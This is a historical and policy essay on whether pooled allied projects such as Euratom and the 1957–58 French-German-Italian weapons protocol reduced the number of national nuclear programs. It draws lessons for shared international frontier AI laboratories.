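# Pooled allied frontier AI projects as a way to forestall national entrants

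## What pooling is meant to achieve and how to tell whether it worked

Several states fund and govern a pooled project together, and may also share its facilities or products. Since the 1950s, governments that feared the spread of a strategic technology have several times offered allies a place in such a project, hoping the allies would then not build the same thing alone. Most of the precedents are nuclear, including Euratom, the European atomic energy community, and the Multilateral Force, an American proposal of the early 1960s for a jointly owned NATO nuclear fleet. The idea has returned for frontier AI models, which are at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. A middle power, with substantial resources but no developer comparable to those of the United States or China, might join a shared laboratory instead of paying for a national one.

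Pooling is meant to reduce the number of entrants. An entrant is a state, or a group of states acting as one, that can develop frontier AI without another's permission, so a pool may itself turn out to be an entrant.

### From the fourth country to the nth

In early 1957 only the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom had nuclear weapons, and officials in Washington called the question of who would be next the "fourth country" problem. The CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of Nuclear Weapons Production in Fourth Countries* (1957), a draft memorandum of 24 May, estimated that Canada could have a first weapon within a year of deciding to build one, France could have one in 1958 and Sweden in 1961. West Germany would need about five years if it could get good uranium ore. The analysts also expected decisions to spread. They thought that if France began production on its own,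 West Germany was "almost certain" to follow, despite its existing promises.

They did not expect a fourth nuclear power to do much to deter a general war with the Soviet Union. They worried more that new nuclear states would press their own interests harder and that a local dispute might then draw in the two superpowers. Official opinion soon became more pessimistic. According to the National Security Archive's *National Intelligence Estimates of the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* (2005), the formal estimate in June 1957 was that new producers were unlikely to make general war materially more likely over ten years. By July 1958, it was that in most cases they would. The 1957 estimate also included a warning that effective international control would become harder to achieve as more countries obtained weapons, because each new program adds a government that must consent to any agreement.

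After France tested a weapon in February 1960, the "fourth country" problem became the "nth country" problem. On 12 February 1963 Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, sent President Kennedy a forecast naming eight more possible nuclear states within ten years. Lavoy's *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (2004) reports that the eight "might" acquire weapons, while Alberque's *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements* (2017) reports that they "would". The memorandum's country ratings, which Lavoy reproduces, favour "might", because McNamara rated motivation as high only for China.

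| Country | Years to a first test, as estimated in 1963 | Motivation, as rated in 1963 | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0–1 | high | first test in October 1964 |
| Israel | 2–3 | moderate to high | operational weapon by May 1967 |
| India | 4–5 | low, but depends on China | first test in May 1974 |
| South Africa | no entry | no entry | six weapons, later dismantled |
| West Germany | 4–5 | moderate | no weapon |
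| Sweden | 2–3 | unclear | weapons research, no weapon |
| Japan | 5–6 | very low, but depends on China | no weapon |
| Australia | unclear | low | no weapon |

A month later, Kennedy (1963) made the warning public in *The President's News Conference*. He said he still wanted a nuclear test ban because he was "haunted" by the feeling that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. He added that a president in the 1970s might face as many as 25.

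By the end of 1973 only two of McNamara's eight, China and Israel, had the bomb. Lavoy gives policy part of the credit, arguing that proliferation slowed because the Johnson administration made stopping it a priority. But he also cites a 1985 US intelligence memorandum, which concluded that the incentives to build the bomb, at least in the developing world, had never been as strong as once thought. Not everyone shared Kennedy's fear in 1963, either. The CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems*, an interagency estimate from June 1963, named eight countries with the means to build weapons, found that only China had started, and predicted no widespread proliferation over the next decade. Anyone who claims that a pooled project prevented a national one therefore has to consider whether the national project was likely in the first place.

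### Fissile material, and what it costs

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Natural uranium is only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the fissile isotope. Enrichment raises that share to a few percent for most power reactors and to around 90 percent for a typical weapon, and a plant built to make reactor fuel can in principle make weapons material. The other main material is plutonium, which forms in uranium fuel while a reactor runs. Reprocessing separates it chemically from the spent fuel. Enrichment and reprocessing plants both have civilian uses, so governments rely on safeguards, which are accounting and inspections meant to detect the diversion of material to weapons.

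The CIA's 1963 estimate described the early stages of the plutonium route as scarcely distinguishable from a peaceful program. It put the cost of making one or two low-yield weapons a year at $140–180 million up to the first detonation and $20–30 million a year after that. A program making 15 to 30 weapons a year would cost $600–700 million up to the first detonation. France had already spent $2.5 billion on its nuclear program, at least two-thirds of it on military work. So a pool could save a great deal of money for an ally that wanted a modern arsenal with missiles to carry it, but rather little for one that wanted a few crude bombs.

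### What an ally gets and what it gives up

An ally that joins a pooled project gets protection, some say in decisions, and a technology it would otherwise have to pay for in full. These benefits may only give it less reason to build alone, or it may accept them in exchange for a renunciation, which is a binding promise not to run a program outside the pool.

American analysts were already comparing possible offers to allies in 1957. In the CIA memorandum, they judged that an unrestricted supply of American weapons would almost certainly deter allies from making their own, and that a NATO pool in which every member had a voice over use "might" satisfy them for some time. They thought such a pool, together with a limited disarmament agreement, could delay French production for a substantial period. But France could still produce weapons at a few months' notice, and a serious quarrel with Washington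 could revive its wish to do so.

The terms on which a country might forgo its own bomb also varied. According to the State Department's study *Nuclear Weapons Production in Fourth Countries* (31 May 1957), France would probably want the weapons under French control. A joint command might delay a French bomb if France had enough say in it and some assurance that the supplier could not withdraw the weapons unilaterally. Stationing American or British nuclear forces in France would probably not be enough. West Germany mainly wanted equal treatment with other NATO forces, and would probably accept delivery systems without warheads. Sweden would probably refuse any gift of weapons because accepting would compromise its neutrality. The department doubted that cost would decide the matter in either Paris or Bonn. Rostow (1964) drew a general rule from this variation in his memorandum *A Way of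 Thinking About Nuclear Proliferation*, urging officials to look at the specific factors behind each country's decision and act on those directly.

### West Germany's promise of 1954

West Germany, the state that most worried both Washington and Moscow, had already promised not to manufacture atomic, biological or chemical weapons "in its territory". Chancellor Konrad Adenauer made this declaration in October 1954, as part of the settlement that brought the country into NATO. The *Protocol Modifying and Completing the Brussels Treaty* (1954) recorded it, and West Germany agreed to supervision by the Western European Union, the defence body that the treaty's members formed. The members could lift the ban on some other arms, such as long-range missiles and larger warships, by a two-thirds vote, but the protocol contains no such procedure for atomic weapons.

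The promise's wording left gaps. It covered only manufacture on West German soil and did not mention buying weapons or receiving them from an ally. The State Department study noted that Bonn might get around it by arranging production in another country, such as Brazil, though the analysts thought this an unsatisfactory solution. The protocol's definitions also excluded equipment and materials for civilian use or scientific research, and counted only factories "earmarked solely" for weapons. West Germany could therefore build reactors, and even enrichment or reprocessing plants, without breaking the promise.

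Hansard (1954) records a British member of parliament asking the Foreign Secretary, Anthony Eden, to add a protocol on stocks of atomic weapons. Eden answered that the existing controls were adequate. His answer was reasonable in one respect, since NATO and the Western European Union also oversaw the size and armament of West German forces, which left West Germany little room to buy atomic weapons openly. The promise was much weaker against a slow build-up of civilian capability or a joint program on a partner's soil.

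### How AI differs

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms and compute, the processing capacity used to train and run models. Skilled people are needed to combine them. Training produces a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, and whoever holds the weights can run and modify the model.

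Compute is the input that most resembles fissile material. Advanced chips are physical objects, they come from a highly concentrated supply chain, and large training runs need thousands of them in data centers that draw a lot of power. Sastry and colleagues point out that data, algorithms and trained models are much harder to control, because one party can share them without losing its own copy. Talented researchers can also move. The researchers who designed the Transformer, which underlies today's large language models, used about as much data and compute as others already had.

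A nuclear consortium can supply a member with reactor fuel without giving it access to the enrichment plant. An AI consortium that shares model weights gives the member a permanent working copy. If it offers only remote access, it can cut members off, which is what the French feared about American warheads. A renunciation would also need careful wording. A promise not to train frontier models "in its territory" would leave a government free to rent compute abroad, much as the 1954 text left room for a factory in Brazil.

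### Five questions for each case

Since the aim is fewer entrants, a project can run well for decades and still fail, and a plan that governments abandon may do some good while they are negotiating it. The same five questions apply to every case, nuclear or not:

1. What did members gain? Security, a vote, cheaper supplies and prestige are different goods, and an ally that wanted one may not accept another in its place.
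2. What did they renounce? The answer depends on the text of the promise, its duration, the checks on it and the cost of leaving.
3. What leaked? Capability leakage is the passage of know-how, staff, designs, materials or models from a shared project to a separate program.
4. How did outsiders react? Rivals may treat the pool as a new threat, and allies left out of it may start programs of their own.
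5. What would have happened otherwise?

The last question is the hardest to answer, as West Germany shows. In a 1963 estimate, the CIA judged that the Germans would keep to peaceful nuclear work for the next few years, but that their interest in a national weapon would rise if they came to doubt that the United States would use nuclear weapons to defend them. According to the National Security Archive, the US embassy in Bonn reaffirmed in April 1966 a judgment that West Germany would "almost certainly not" start a program. If those judgments were right, the American guarantee was the main reason West Germany held back, and a pool deserves credit only for whatever restraint it added.

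### An illustrative count

As a hypothetical example of how the answers combine, suppose five allies each have a 20 percent chance of becoming entrants over some period. The expected number of entrants is the sum of those chances, 5 × 0.20 = 1.0.

Suppose three of the countries form a pool. Each member's chance of becoming an entrant drops to 5 percent, because it benefits from the pool and has signed an agreement not to enter separately. The two countries outside feel exposed, or hire people trained in the pool, and their chances rise to 30 percent each. The expected number of entrants is then 3 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.30 = 0.75, a modest improvement. If the pool can develop the technology without anyone's permission, it counts as another entrant and the total is 1.75.

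The result is sensitive to the assumed chances. With the members at 5 percent, the gain disappears once each outsider's chance reaches 42.5 percent. It also disappears if the pool itself has a one-in-four chance of becoming an entrant, which is plausible, since the American estimate of 1961 listed "Western European groupings" alongside individual states among the likely nuclear candidates. The result depends equally on the starting figure. If each ally's chance had been 10 percent from the start, the expected number of entrants without a pool would have been 0.5, and a pool that brought it to 0.75 would have made things worse.

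An average also doesn't show how much the countries' decisions depend on one another. If the five chose independently, the pool would raise the probability of no entrants from about 33 to 42 percent, not counting the pool itself as an entrant. But the 1957 analysts expected West Germany to follow France. When one program sets off another, preventing the first also makes the second less likely, so it is worth more than that country's own contribution to the average.

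### Whether fewer is better

Counting entrants assumes that each one adds risk. Those who want fewer frontier AI developers argue that a laboratory that fears being overtaken will cut short its safety testing, and that each additional laboratory makes a joint slowdown harder to arrange. The CIA's 1963 estimate similarly tied the risk of accidental nuclear detonation to the number of countries with programs, partly because safety measures are expensive and "temptingly easy to dispense with".

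Others fear the concentration of power more than a race. If two governments and a handful of companies control the strongest systems, everyone else depends on their goodwill, and a pool that persuades allies not to build their own makes that dependence permanent. Sastry and colleagues list a joint AI megaproject among the things compute policy could support, and centralization of power among the risks of such policy. The objection has a nuclear precedent too, since CIA analysts conceded in 1957 that nuclear weapons in more Western hands might leave smaller nations less open to Soviet threats.

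Whether other states hold back may also depend on what the leaders do. After China's first nuclear test, President Johnson appointed the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation, whose members thought other states were unlikely to abstain from nuclear weapons indefinitely while the United States and the Soviet Union kept racing each other. Pooling among allies does not by itself slow a race between the leaders.

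## Euratom and the limits on West Germany's nuclear options

West Germany's promise of 1954 did not restrict its civilian nuclear work, which Euratom put under common rules. The community's six founding members, Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany, signed the treaty in Rome on 25 March 1957, together with the one creating the European Common Market. Some of the project's founders had wanted all six to give up nuclear weapons. The final treaty allowed inspectors into civilian plants in every member state but not into the French weapons program.

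### How the French exception arose

In August 1954 the French parliament rejected the European Defence Community, a plan for a joint army, partly because influential people in France believed it would rule out a French bomb. Jean Monnet, who headed the European Coal and Steel Community, then looked for a safer field to restart integration in. Skogmar (1999), in *The United States, Euratom and European Integration 1955-1957*, reports that by February 1955 he favoured atomic energy, which seemed very promising and had no established interests to fight. Monnet wanted a community for peaceful purposes only, with equal rights for France and West Germany. He thought American nuclear protection was enough without a European bomb.

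Some of Monnet's collaborators later credited the idea to Louis Armand, an official at the French atomic energy commission (the CEA) who was studying European energy supply. Western Europe paid about twice as much for energy as the United States, and nuclear power looked like a way to import less coal and oil. The committee that Armand led in 1955 proposed a central agency with a monopoly over nuclear materials. The committee left out military uses to avoid disturbing opinion in the six countries.

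Monnet raised the military question openly on 18 January 1956, when his Action Committee for the United States of Europe, a group of party and trade union leaders from the six countries, demanded a community that would buy and own all nuclear fuel and serve only peaceful ends. Under this plan, every member would have given up building its own bomb, as only West Germany had done so far. The German Social Democrats, then in opposition, liked the plan for that reason.

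France's nuclear program was about a tenth the size of Britain's and lacked enrichment technology. France asked Britain for help at the end of 1954, but Britain refused a few months later because Washington objected. According to CVCE's *Euratom and France's military plans*, a file from the University of Luxembourg's archive on European integration, the CEA's managers and most French politicians hoped their Euratom partners would pay for part of France's civilian program, which would free French money for the military one. Euratom, a pool meant to restrain national programs, could therefore have helped to finance France's.

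In February 1956 two senior French figures told the US Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, that France would never permanently give up a weapon that others had. Dulles suggested a pause of perhaps five years instead. In April the Belgian foreign minister, Paul-Henri Spaak, who chaired the negotiations, proposed a similar pause, in which no member would test a bomb for five years and Euratom would then vote on whether members could regain the right to make weapons. The French government interpreted this as a promise not to test for four or five years, which would not delay its program, since no French bomb would be ready sooner. With that assurance, the National Assembly voted for Euratom in July by 332 to 181.

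West German negotiators answered that if France kept a military program, inspectors should see it too. They feared that the French would use Euratom to study German technology while hiding their own behind military secrecy. Chancellor Adenauer and the French prime minister, Guy Mollet, settled most of the dispute in Paris in early November 1956, at the height of the Suez crisis, just after the United States had disowned the Franco-British operation in Egypt. Adenauer accepted that France could do the research needed to explode a device within four years. Mollet allowed exceptions to Euratom's monopoly on supply and promised to work to complete the two treaties together. In January 1957, by CVCE's account, Adenauer also gave up inspection of defence plants because he was determined that the Common Market talks should succeed.

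### Bonn's divided government

Adenauer supported Euratom mainly to improve relations with France and advance European integration, and he overruled reluctant ministers to keep the talks going. His economics minister, Ludwig Erhard, and much of German industry saw the plan as French state control under a European name. They also doubted that France had much to teach them. West Germany was at least ten years behind the leaders in nuclear technology, and its companies expected to catch up faster by working with American and British firms.

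Franz Josef Strauss, the minister for atomic affairs, made the same case in Washington in May 1956. He said that without Britain, Euratom would be "five blinds and one half-blind", the half-blind member being France. In his talks with Dulles, published in the State Department's Foreign Relations of the United States, he accepted joint research and "all kinds of control through registration" but refused common ownership of fissile material, a purchasing monopoly and any duty to exchange patent information. His objections were partly commercial, but Skogmar writes that Strauss privately admitted he largely wanted to keep a German weapon possible.

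Adenauer may have supported Euratom partly as a way around the restraint it was supposed to place on West Germany. Lahti (2009), in *Security Cooperation as a Way to Stop the Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, cites evidence that in autumn 1956 Adenauer told his cabinet he wanted West Germany to be able to produce nuclear weapons as soon as possible, and that Euratom would eventually offer a way to get them. He also reminded ministers of a remark by Dulles implying that the 1954 promise might lapse if circumstances changed fundamentally. Adenauer had reason to exaggerate, because he was trying to win over ministers who disliked the plan, but Lahti thinks he probably also meant what he said.

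### Washington's reasons

The Eisenhower administration wanted a united Western Europe, and Dulles cared most about keeping West Germany in it. In a January 1956 memorandum to Eisenhower, he argued that a single institution with real powers of inspection would make it easier to control military uses of atomic energy in all six countries, tie Germany more firmly to Western Europe, and set a precedent for other regions. That May, he told Strauss it was "appalling to contemplate a multiplicity of uncontrolled national atomic developments".

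Dulles avoided open pressure, which had backfired over the European Defence Community, and relied on incentives. He told the six governments that a community with real authority could expect much more American help than its members could get separately. He also kept negotiating with individual countries, which gave France and West Germany a reason to finish the treaty, since each worried that Washington might make a separate deal with the other. On 24 May 1956, days before the six foreign ministers met in Venice, Dulles sent American embassies the terms to pass on. The United States would deal directly with Euratom only if it had effective common authority, in particular over safeguards. Euratom's power over fuel should be as complete as ownership, even if members did not call it ownership.

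### What the treaty allowed and what it prevented

The treaty's rules on nuclear materials are in three chapters, on supplies, safeguards and ownership. The Swedish legal site lagen.nu reproduces the 1957 text.

Article 52 set up a Supply Agency under the Euratom Commission, the community's five-member executive. The Agency had a right of option on ores, source materials (chiefly natural uranium) and special fissile materials (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium) produced in the member states. Under Article 57, this meant that producers had to offer it their output before using, transferring or storing it. The Agency also had the exclusive right to sign supply contracts for material from inside or outside the community. On paper, a German company could not import uranium or sell plutonium to a neighbour without going through the Agency.

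The article that created the Agency also barred it from discriminating between users because of what they meant to do with the material, unless the use was unlawful or broke a foreign supplier's conditions. The Agency therefore could not withhold fuel from a lawful German project on the suspicion that the project might one day help a weapons program. Article 62 let a producer keep the plutonium it made and use it for its own needs, under inspection. Under Article 66, users could sign contracts abroad for a year at a time if the Commission found that the Agency could not deliver in reasonable time or could do so only at excessive prices.

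The Germans had fought for that last exception. France and Belgium had the only known uranium deposits among the six, and according to CVCE's *Euratom’s monopoly over the supply of fissile materials*, one of France's main aims was to prevent an independent German atomic industry. In December 1956 the French delegation asked for ten years of preferential supplies for its own program. The exceptions protected German industry from a French-dominated Agency, but they weakened the control that Washington had wanted. Dulles had warned in May that letting members buy elsewhere "seems to strike at heart of Euratom concept".

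Euratom's safeguards were stronger. Article 77 made the Commission responsible for checking that materials were "not diverted from their intended uses as declared by the users". Operators had to describe their plants and keep accounts of their materials. Inspectors had access at all times to the places, data and people they needed. If they were refused entry, the president of the Court of Justice had three days to rule on an order to admit them. Penalties for companies ranged from a warning to the loss of their nuclear material.

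If a West German utility had declared a reactor for electricity and the government had then wanted its plutonium for a bomb, the operator would have had to falsify its accounts or turn inspectors away, and either step risked alerting five other governments. But inspectors only compared declarations with actual use. They did not judge whether a program was larger than it needed to be. The three chapters also did not forbid a member to build its own enrichment or reprocessing plant or to collect plutonium openly, so West Germany could come quite close to a weapon without breaking their rules.

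Article 84 exempted material from safeguards while it was being specially processed for defence, and afterwards once it was in a military establishment. France used this exemption for its weapons plants, but the article does not mention France, and any member could use it. Only the 1954 promise stopped West Germany from using it to shield a weapons plant of its own. France also decided where its civilian work ended and its military work began, which determined how much the inspectors saw.

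Under Article 86, all special fissile material subject to safeguards belonged to the community. Article 87 gave whoever properly held it the "unlimited right of use and consumption", within the rules on safeguards, supply, health and safety. Adenauer had resisted common ownership until the final conference in February 1957 and accepted it in exchange for that clause. The resulting ownership was close to an accounting device, since the Agency recorded the material's value in a special account but the holder kept the material and bore any gain or loss. Community ownership gave Washington nearly what it had asked for, but it did not take plutonium out of German hands or cover French military material, which was outside the safeguards.

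### The European isotope separation plant

Supply rules matter less to a country that can enrich uranium itself. From the start of the negotiations, France asked the six to build a shared enrichment (isotope separation) plant. *Plans for a European isotope separation plant*, by Deschamps, traces the proposal from July 1955, when the French delegation first raised it. The estimated cost was about 50 billion French francs. France spent four times as much on nuclear work as its five partners combined but still wanted them to share the cost. The plant would take five to seven years to build and use enormous amounts of electricity. Comparable American plants, which used gaseous diffusion, consumed about 12 percent of the electricity generated in the United States in 1956.

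At first the plan moved quickly. In November 1955 experts from all six countries agreed that Europe urgently needed enriched uranium, and France wanted construction to start by early 1957.

American officials disagreed about how to respond. On 6 December 1955 the State Department's European regional office proposed that the United States hand over the designs, give technical help and lend part of the money. A common European authority would run the plant, perhaps in the Saar, on the Franco-German border, and inspections would assure Washington that the product was used only for peaceful purposes. The office thought no other offer could still shape how Europe developed nuclear energy. Gerard Smith, Dulles's adviser on atomic energy, objected two days later. He wrote that with such a plant Europe would no longer need American fuel, and Washington would be "giving up our monopoly on marketable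 enriched uranium". He also argued that because the weapons program was already paying for the large American plants, their fuel should be much cheaper than anything a new European plant could make.

In January 1956 members of the US Atomic Energy Commission took Smith's side. One of them, Thomas Murray, wanted to keep the French away from gaseous diffusion in particular. On 22 February President Eisenhower offered 20,000 kilograms of uranium-235 for power and research programs abroad, but said nothing about sharing the technology. In a later study, the Commission recommended that up to half of the uranium go to Euratom, but conceded that part ownership of an enrichment plant might do more for nuclear integration than anything else the United States could offer.

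Within weeks Spaak acknowledged that the American offer made a European plant less important. In November Washington published its prices, which according to Deschamps were less than half what the European plant was expected to charge. Some Europeans suspected dumping, with higher prices to follow once Europe depended on American fuel. In December France proposed that the six commit to start building on 1 July 1957. The three experts the governments had appointed to plan a nuclear power program, including Armand, visited the United States in February and came back advising against the plant. At the study group's last meeting, in May 1957, only France wanted to build it immediately. France made a final appeal in November, without success.

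Deschamps says the American offer was meant to dissuade the six, and France above all, from building a plant. Smith's memorandum shows that at least one senior official wanted to protect the monopoly. Price was one obstacle to the plant, but France's partners also feared that its output could end up in bombs. Skogmar adds that the Germans were hardly willing to pay for a plant while France alone kept its right to make weapons. Cheap fuel gave them a good commercial reason to refuse a plant they already distrusted.

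The offer persuaded the states that wanted fuel, but France wanted independence. Once it saw that the shared plant was unlikely, it decided to build a national one despite the cost. The United States had kept enrichment out of the pool but had not stopped France from pursuing it, and Euratom lost much of its appeal to the French. West Germany also developed enrichment technology outside the pool. According to Lahti, German researchers were working on gas centrifuges, which can enrich uranium on a much smaller scale than diffusion plants, and sold a research centrifuge to Brazil. In July 1960 Eisenhower persuaded the allies to accept security restrictions on such work.

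American supply continued under an agreement signed in November 1958 and reproduced in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Agreement for Cooperation with Euratom* (1959). The United States would sell the community up to 30,000 kilograms of uranium-235 in power-reactor fuel enriched to at most 20 percent. It would also lend up to $135 million toward American-type reactors with a total capacity of about one million kilowatts. Euratom kept legal title to the fuel and inspected it with its own staff. The United States normally insisted on inspecting exported material itself, and Skogmar writes that it never accepted self-inspection from anyone else.

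### A French bomb and no German one

France tested its first nuclear bomb in February 1960, while West Germany built no nuclear weapon. Euratom had not delayed the French bomb, since the treaty was written to exempt French military work.

The central control of supply soon lost its importance. New uranium deposits turned shortage into surplus and prices fell, so buyers had little need for an agency to ration uranium. The American reactor program went badly, partly because French governments under Charles de Gaulle, who returned to power in 1958, wanted to avoid depending on the United States. Skogmar concludes that some of the clauses on supply and ownership stopped having any practical effect. However, the same right of option and exclusive contracting right are still in force in *Article 52* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2016).

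Euratom also disappointed its founders as an industrial project. *Rethinking Nuclear Integration*, a paper on Italy, France and the nuclear business, describes a crisis in 1965 and stagnation from 1967 to 1969, after which Euratom turned to research such as nuclear fusion. The Euratom Commission tried until 1969 to build a large fast breeder, a reactor designed to make more fissile material than it consumes. According to *How (Not) to Build a Fast Breeder Reactor within Euratom*, Italian, French and West German utilities chose to build it outside Euratom. German nuclear work remained largely national, and Lahti finds that cooperation with the United States mattered more to it than Euratom did.

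Euratom had few weapons secrets to leak because it had no shared enrichment plant and French military work stayed separate, but outsiders still worried about it. Soviet propaganda portrayed it as Bonn's way to a bomb, though Moscow later valued its inspections. Britain preferred a looser arrangement among a wider group of European states and suggested that this group share a reprocessing plant, a proposal Dulles treated as a threat to Euratom.

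The inspections were the part of Euratom that lasted. Skogmar, simplifying somewhat, calls Euratom a "temporary instrument" for making sure West Germany stayed without nuclear weapons until it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. West Germany's 1954 promise had not seemed fully reliable, and Euratom added inspectors who could check German plants. Strauss's campaign against the treaty lends this view some support, because he expected the controls to limit what Germany could do.

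Lahti gives the credit to American protection. In her account, NATO made the American guarantee credible enough for Bonn to go without its own bomb, while allied troops on German soil and the likely reaction of other powers made a national program very dangerous. American diplomats in Germany reported in March 1957 that they saw no government plan or popular demand for such a program, except possibly among people around Strauss. That summer the State Department expected that West Germany would want to develop nuclear weapons with other Europeans if the American guarantee stopped being credible.

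Inspection helps explain why West Germany would have struggled to run a secret program, but not why Bonn never openly asked to be released from its promise, or why it did not build up its civilian plants and then leave Euratom's controls. The alliance explains those choices better, because it affected whether West Germany wanted a bomb and what would happen if it tried to get one.

Euratom itself did less to limit West Germany's nuclear options, and in part it expanded them. By reassuring the neighbours, it made a large German nuclear industry politically acceptable, and that industry brought the country closer to being able to make a weapon. In early 1960, for example, the atomic ministry agreed to buy a heavy-water reactor that could produce plutonium as well as electricity, although commercial companies did not consider the design competitive. Lahti sees a hint of military interest in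 such choices, but notes that governments often judge reactor economics badly. Euratom's rules would at least have required the plutonium to be recorded.

The treaty did even less to settle what West Germany might do with partners. In 1957, the year he signed it, Adenauer was already discussing joint nuclear weapons work with France and Italy.

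## The French, German and Italian nuclear weapons agreement of 1957–58

In late November 1957 the defence ministers of France, West Germany and Italy signed a secret protocol on developing and making weapons together. In April 1958 they agreed to share the cost of a French enrichment plant. Historians call the arrangement F-I-G, after the three countries' initials. Badalassi and Gloriant, in *France, Germany, and Nuclear Deterrence*, describe it as the only project in which France and West Germany planned to produce nuclear weapons jointly. Euratom had put inspectors into German plants, whereas F-I-G could have let West Germany contribute money and scientists to making a bomb. The nuclear side of F-I-G lasted about seven months, until Charles de Gaulle returned to power and suspended it.

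### From Colomb-Béchar to the secret protocol

As early as 1954, some French officers had proposed a European atomic force built on French and German money and science. That December, according to Massimiliano Moretti's chapter in Bini and Londero's *Nuclear Italy* (2017), French officials told Pietro Quaroni, the Italian ambassador in Paris, that they wanted France, Germany and Italy to form the core of a European arms pool. The pool might be limited to atomic weapons, electronics and aviation. They said Italy had to be included, despite its limited means, because a purely Franco-German arrangement was politically inconceivable. Quaroni thought the scheme would be unworkable for at least twenty years.

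French political support for nuclear weapons predated the agreement. According to US Embassy Paris' *Memorandum for Gerard Smith* (1956), the French defence minister, Maurice Bourgès-Maunoury, told the American ambassador in December 1956 that almost all the important political groups now agreed on producing them. A month later Franz Josef Strauss, West Germany's defence minister, toured French weapons sites, including Colomb-Béchar in French Algeria. He and Bourgès-Maunoury set up a committee of at most fifteen officers and technicians to identify subjects for joint research. They promised to keep NATO informed and to let any other member join.

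In August 1957, the atomic energy adviser at the US embassy in Paris sent Washington the text of this agreement, which does not mention warheads (Isenbergh 1957). The Germans were reportedly most interested in anti-aircraft missiles, a new tank and anti-tank weapons.

Chancellor Adenauer's one doubt about working with France alone was what to do about Italy. In February 1957 German officials told Italian diplomats that the French were especially keen on nuclear weapons research, and that Bonn wanted more countries involved. In October the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, and showed that its rockets would soon be able to reach American cities. This gave Europeans more reason to doubt that the United States would risk those cities for them. In mid-November the French cabinet concluded that if Washington and London went on discriminating against their partners, France would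 consider making nuclear weapons with German and Italian help.

A few days later, Strauss reached terms with the new French defence minister, Jacques Chaban-Delmas, and the two then signed the protocol with their Italian colleague, Paolo Emilio Taviani. Moretti dates the signing to 28 November, but the published French text is dated 25 November. The protocol provided for joint production of aircraft and missiles and a common approach to nuclear research. In Moretti's summary, it "contemplated the possibility of atomic military cooperation", which falls well short of ordering warheads.

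### Three ministers, three purposes

Chaban-Delmas represented a government that already had a weapons program and wanted others to help pay for it. Strauss wanted modern weapons for the German forces. His remarks during the Euratom talks suggest that he also wanted to keep a German bomb possible, though not necessarily one under German command. *Growing Revelation of West German Interest in Nuclear Striking Force in Europe*, a State Department intelligence report by Cumming from February 1960, found that Adenauer and his advisers wanted a strategic nuclear force in Europe that the United States did not control alone. But it found no evidence that West Germany then had the will to make atomic weapons or to put any under national control.

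Taviani was the most explicit about warheads. On 14 January 1958 he told American diplomats in Rome that the three countries meant to produce modern arms together, so that each would have a "small stockpile" of atomic warheads by 1963. He attributed the plan to doubts about the American guarantee. Yet within weeks he described Italy's role as mainly providing political "ballast", and hoped that Washington would help France in a way that let Germany and Italy share the results. The American ambassador, David Zellerbach, thought the Italians had little money or technical talent to contribute and simply did not want to be left out.

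In another chapter of the same volume, Leopoldo Nuti explains that Italian diplomats expected allies with access to nuclear weapons to make the important decisions in NATO and the rest to lose influence. But Italy's Supreme Defense Council repeatedly concluded that no European ally could afford an effective deterrent alone. Italy was therefore unlikely to start a national program, and F-I-G offered it a way to obtain warheads that it would not have pursued by itself.

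### A way round the 1954 promise

In early 1957 the French defence minister described an arrangement that would respect the wording of West Germany's promise, which covered only manufacture on its own soil. Restricted items could be made in France, tested jointly in Algeria and stored in both France and West Germany. He said the program excluded atomic materials. If the governments later dropped that exclusion, the same arrangement would also work for warheads.

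In February 1957, British Foreign Office officials told the US embassy in London that the real danger would come in about ten years, when the Germans would have got around the ban and have weapons from the joint research. The US embassy in Paris disagreed. It saw no sign that France would help the Germans make atomic weapons and wanted Washington to support the joint work. According to the memorandum that Isenbergh forwarded in August, West Germany might evade its promise "with the connivance of the French", but this was unlikely, as the embassy in Paris had said. The three ministers signed their protocol less than four months later.

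### Alarm in London and restraint in Washington

Britain could have asked to join, but its officials feared that membership would bring pressure to share American secrets. They also worried that the Soviet Union might feel threatened if West Germany came close to acquiring nuclear weapons. So Britain opened separate talks with France and West Germany, hoping to turn them into a three-way arrangement. British ministers had briefly considered a European nuclear force at the end of 1956, as Melissen (1994) notes in *Nuclearizing NATO, 1957–1959*.

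The secrecy of the November protocol added to British suspicion. *Telegram from Jean Chauvel to Christian Pineau* (Chauvel, 1958) describes a meeting of the Western European Union in London on 12 February 1958. The British representative, Sir Anthony Rumbold, asked whether the three governments had signed anything else, which weapons their agreement covered and how other countries could take part. He also suggested that members send the organisation copies of all their bilateral agreements.

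Washington learned more from the participants. On 6 December 1957 the Italian foreign minister, Giuseppe Pella, admitted under questioning by Dulles that the talks had covered atomic warheads as well as missiles. US Embassy Paris (1958) reported on 1 February that Jean Laloy, the French foreign ministry's director of European affairs, had confided his apprehensions about shared nuclear weapons research to an American official. After Taviani's disclosure the State Department decided against a formal protest, because trying to stop the three countries might push them further towards production. Zellerbach saw some advantage in the project, because he preferred it to France becoming strong on its own.

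### NATO's counter-offer

At a NATO summit in Paris in December 1957, the United States offered its allies another way to gain access to nuclear weapons. It would stockpile warheads in Europe for allied forces to use in a war, and supply intermediate-range missiles to countries willing to host them. The allies would operate the delivery systems while the warheads stayed in American custody. This arrangement became the basis of nuclear sharing, which later alliance proposals were meant to extend.

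The United States limited what it would share in its 1959 agreement with West Germany, printed in the UN Treaty Series' *Abkommen USA BRD Zusammenarbeit auf dem Gebiet der Verwendung von Atomenergie* (1960). It agreed to transfer non-nuclear parts of weapons systems to improve German training and readiness, but not atomic weapons, their non-nuclear components or special nuclear materials. According to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the Netherlands, Turkey and Greece obtained similar agreements in 1959, and Italy followed in early 1961.

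West Germany and Italy found the offer attractive. According to an American record published by the National Security Archive, the German chancellor said he was confident that his parliament would approve storing nuclear weapons in the country. Italy accepted American Jupiter missiles. France had less to gain because it wanted warheads that no ally could withhold.

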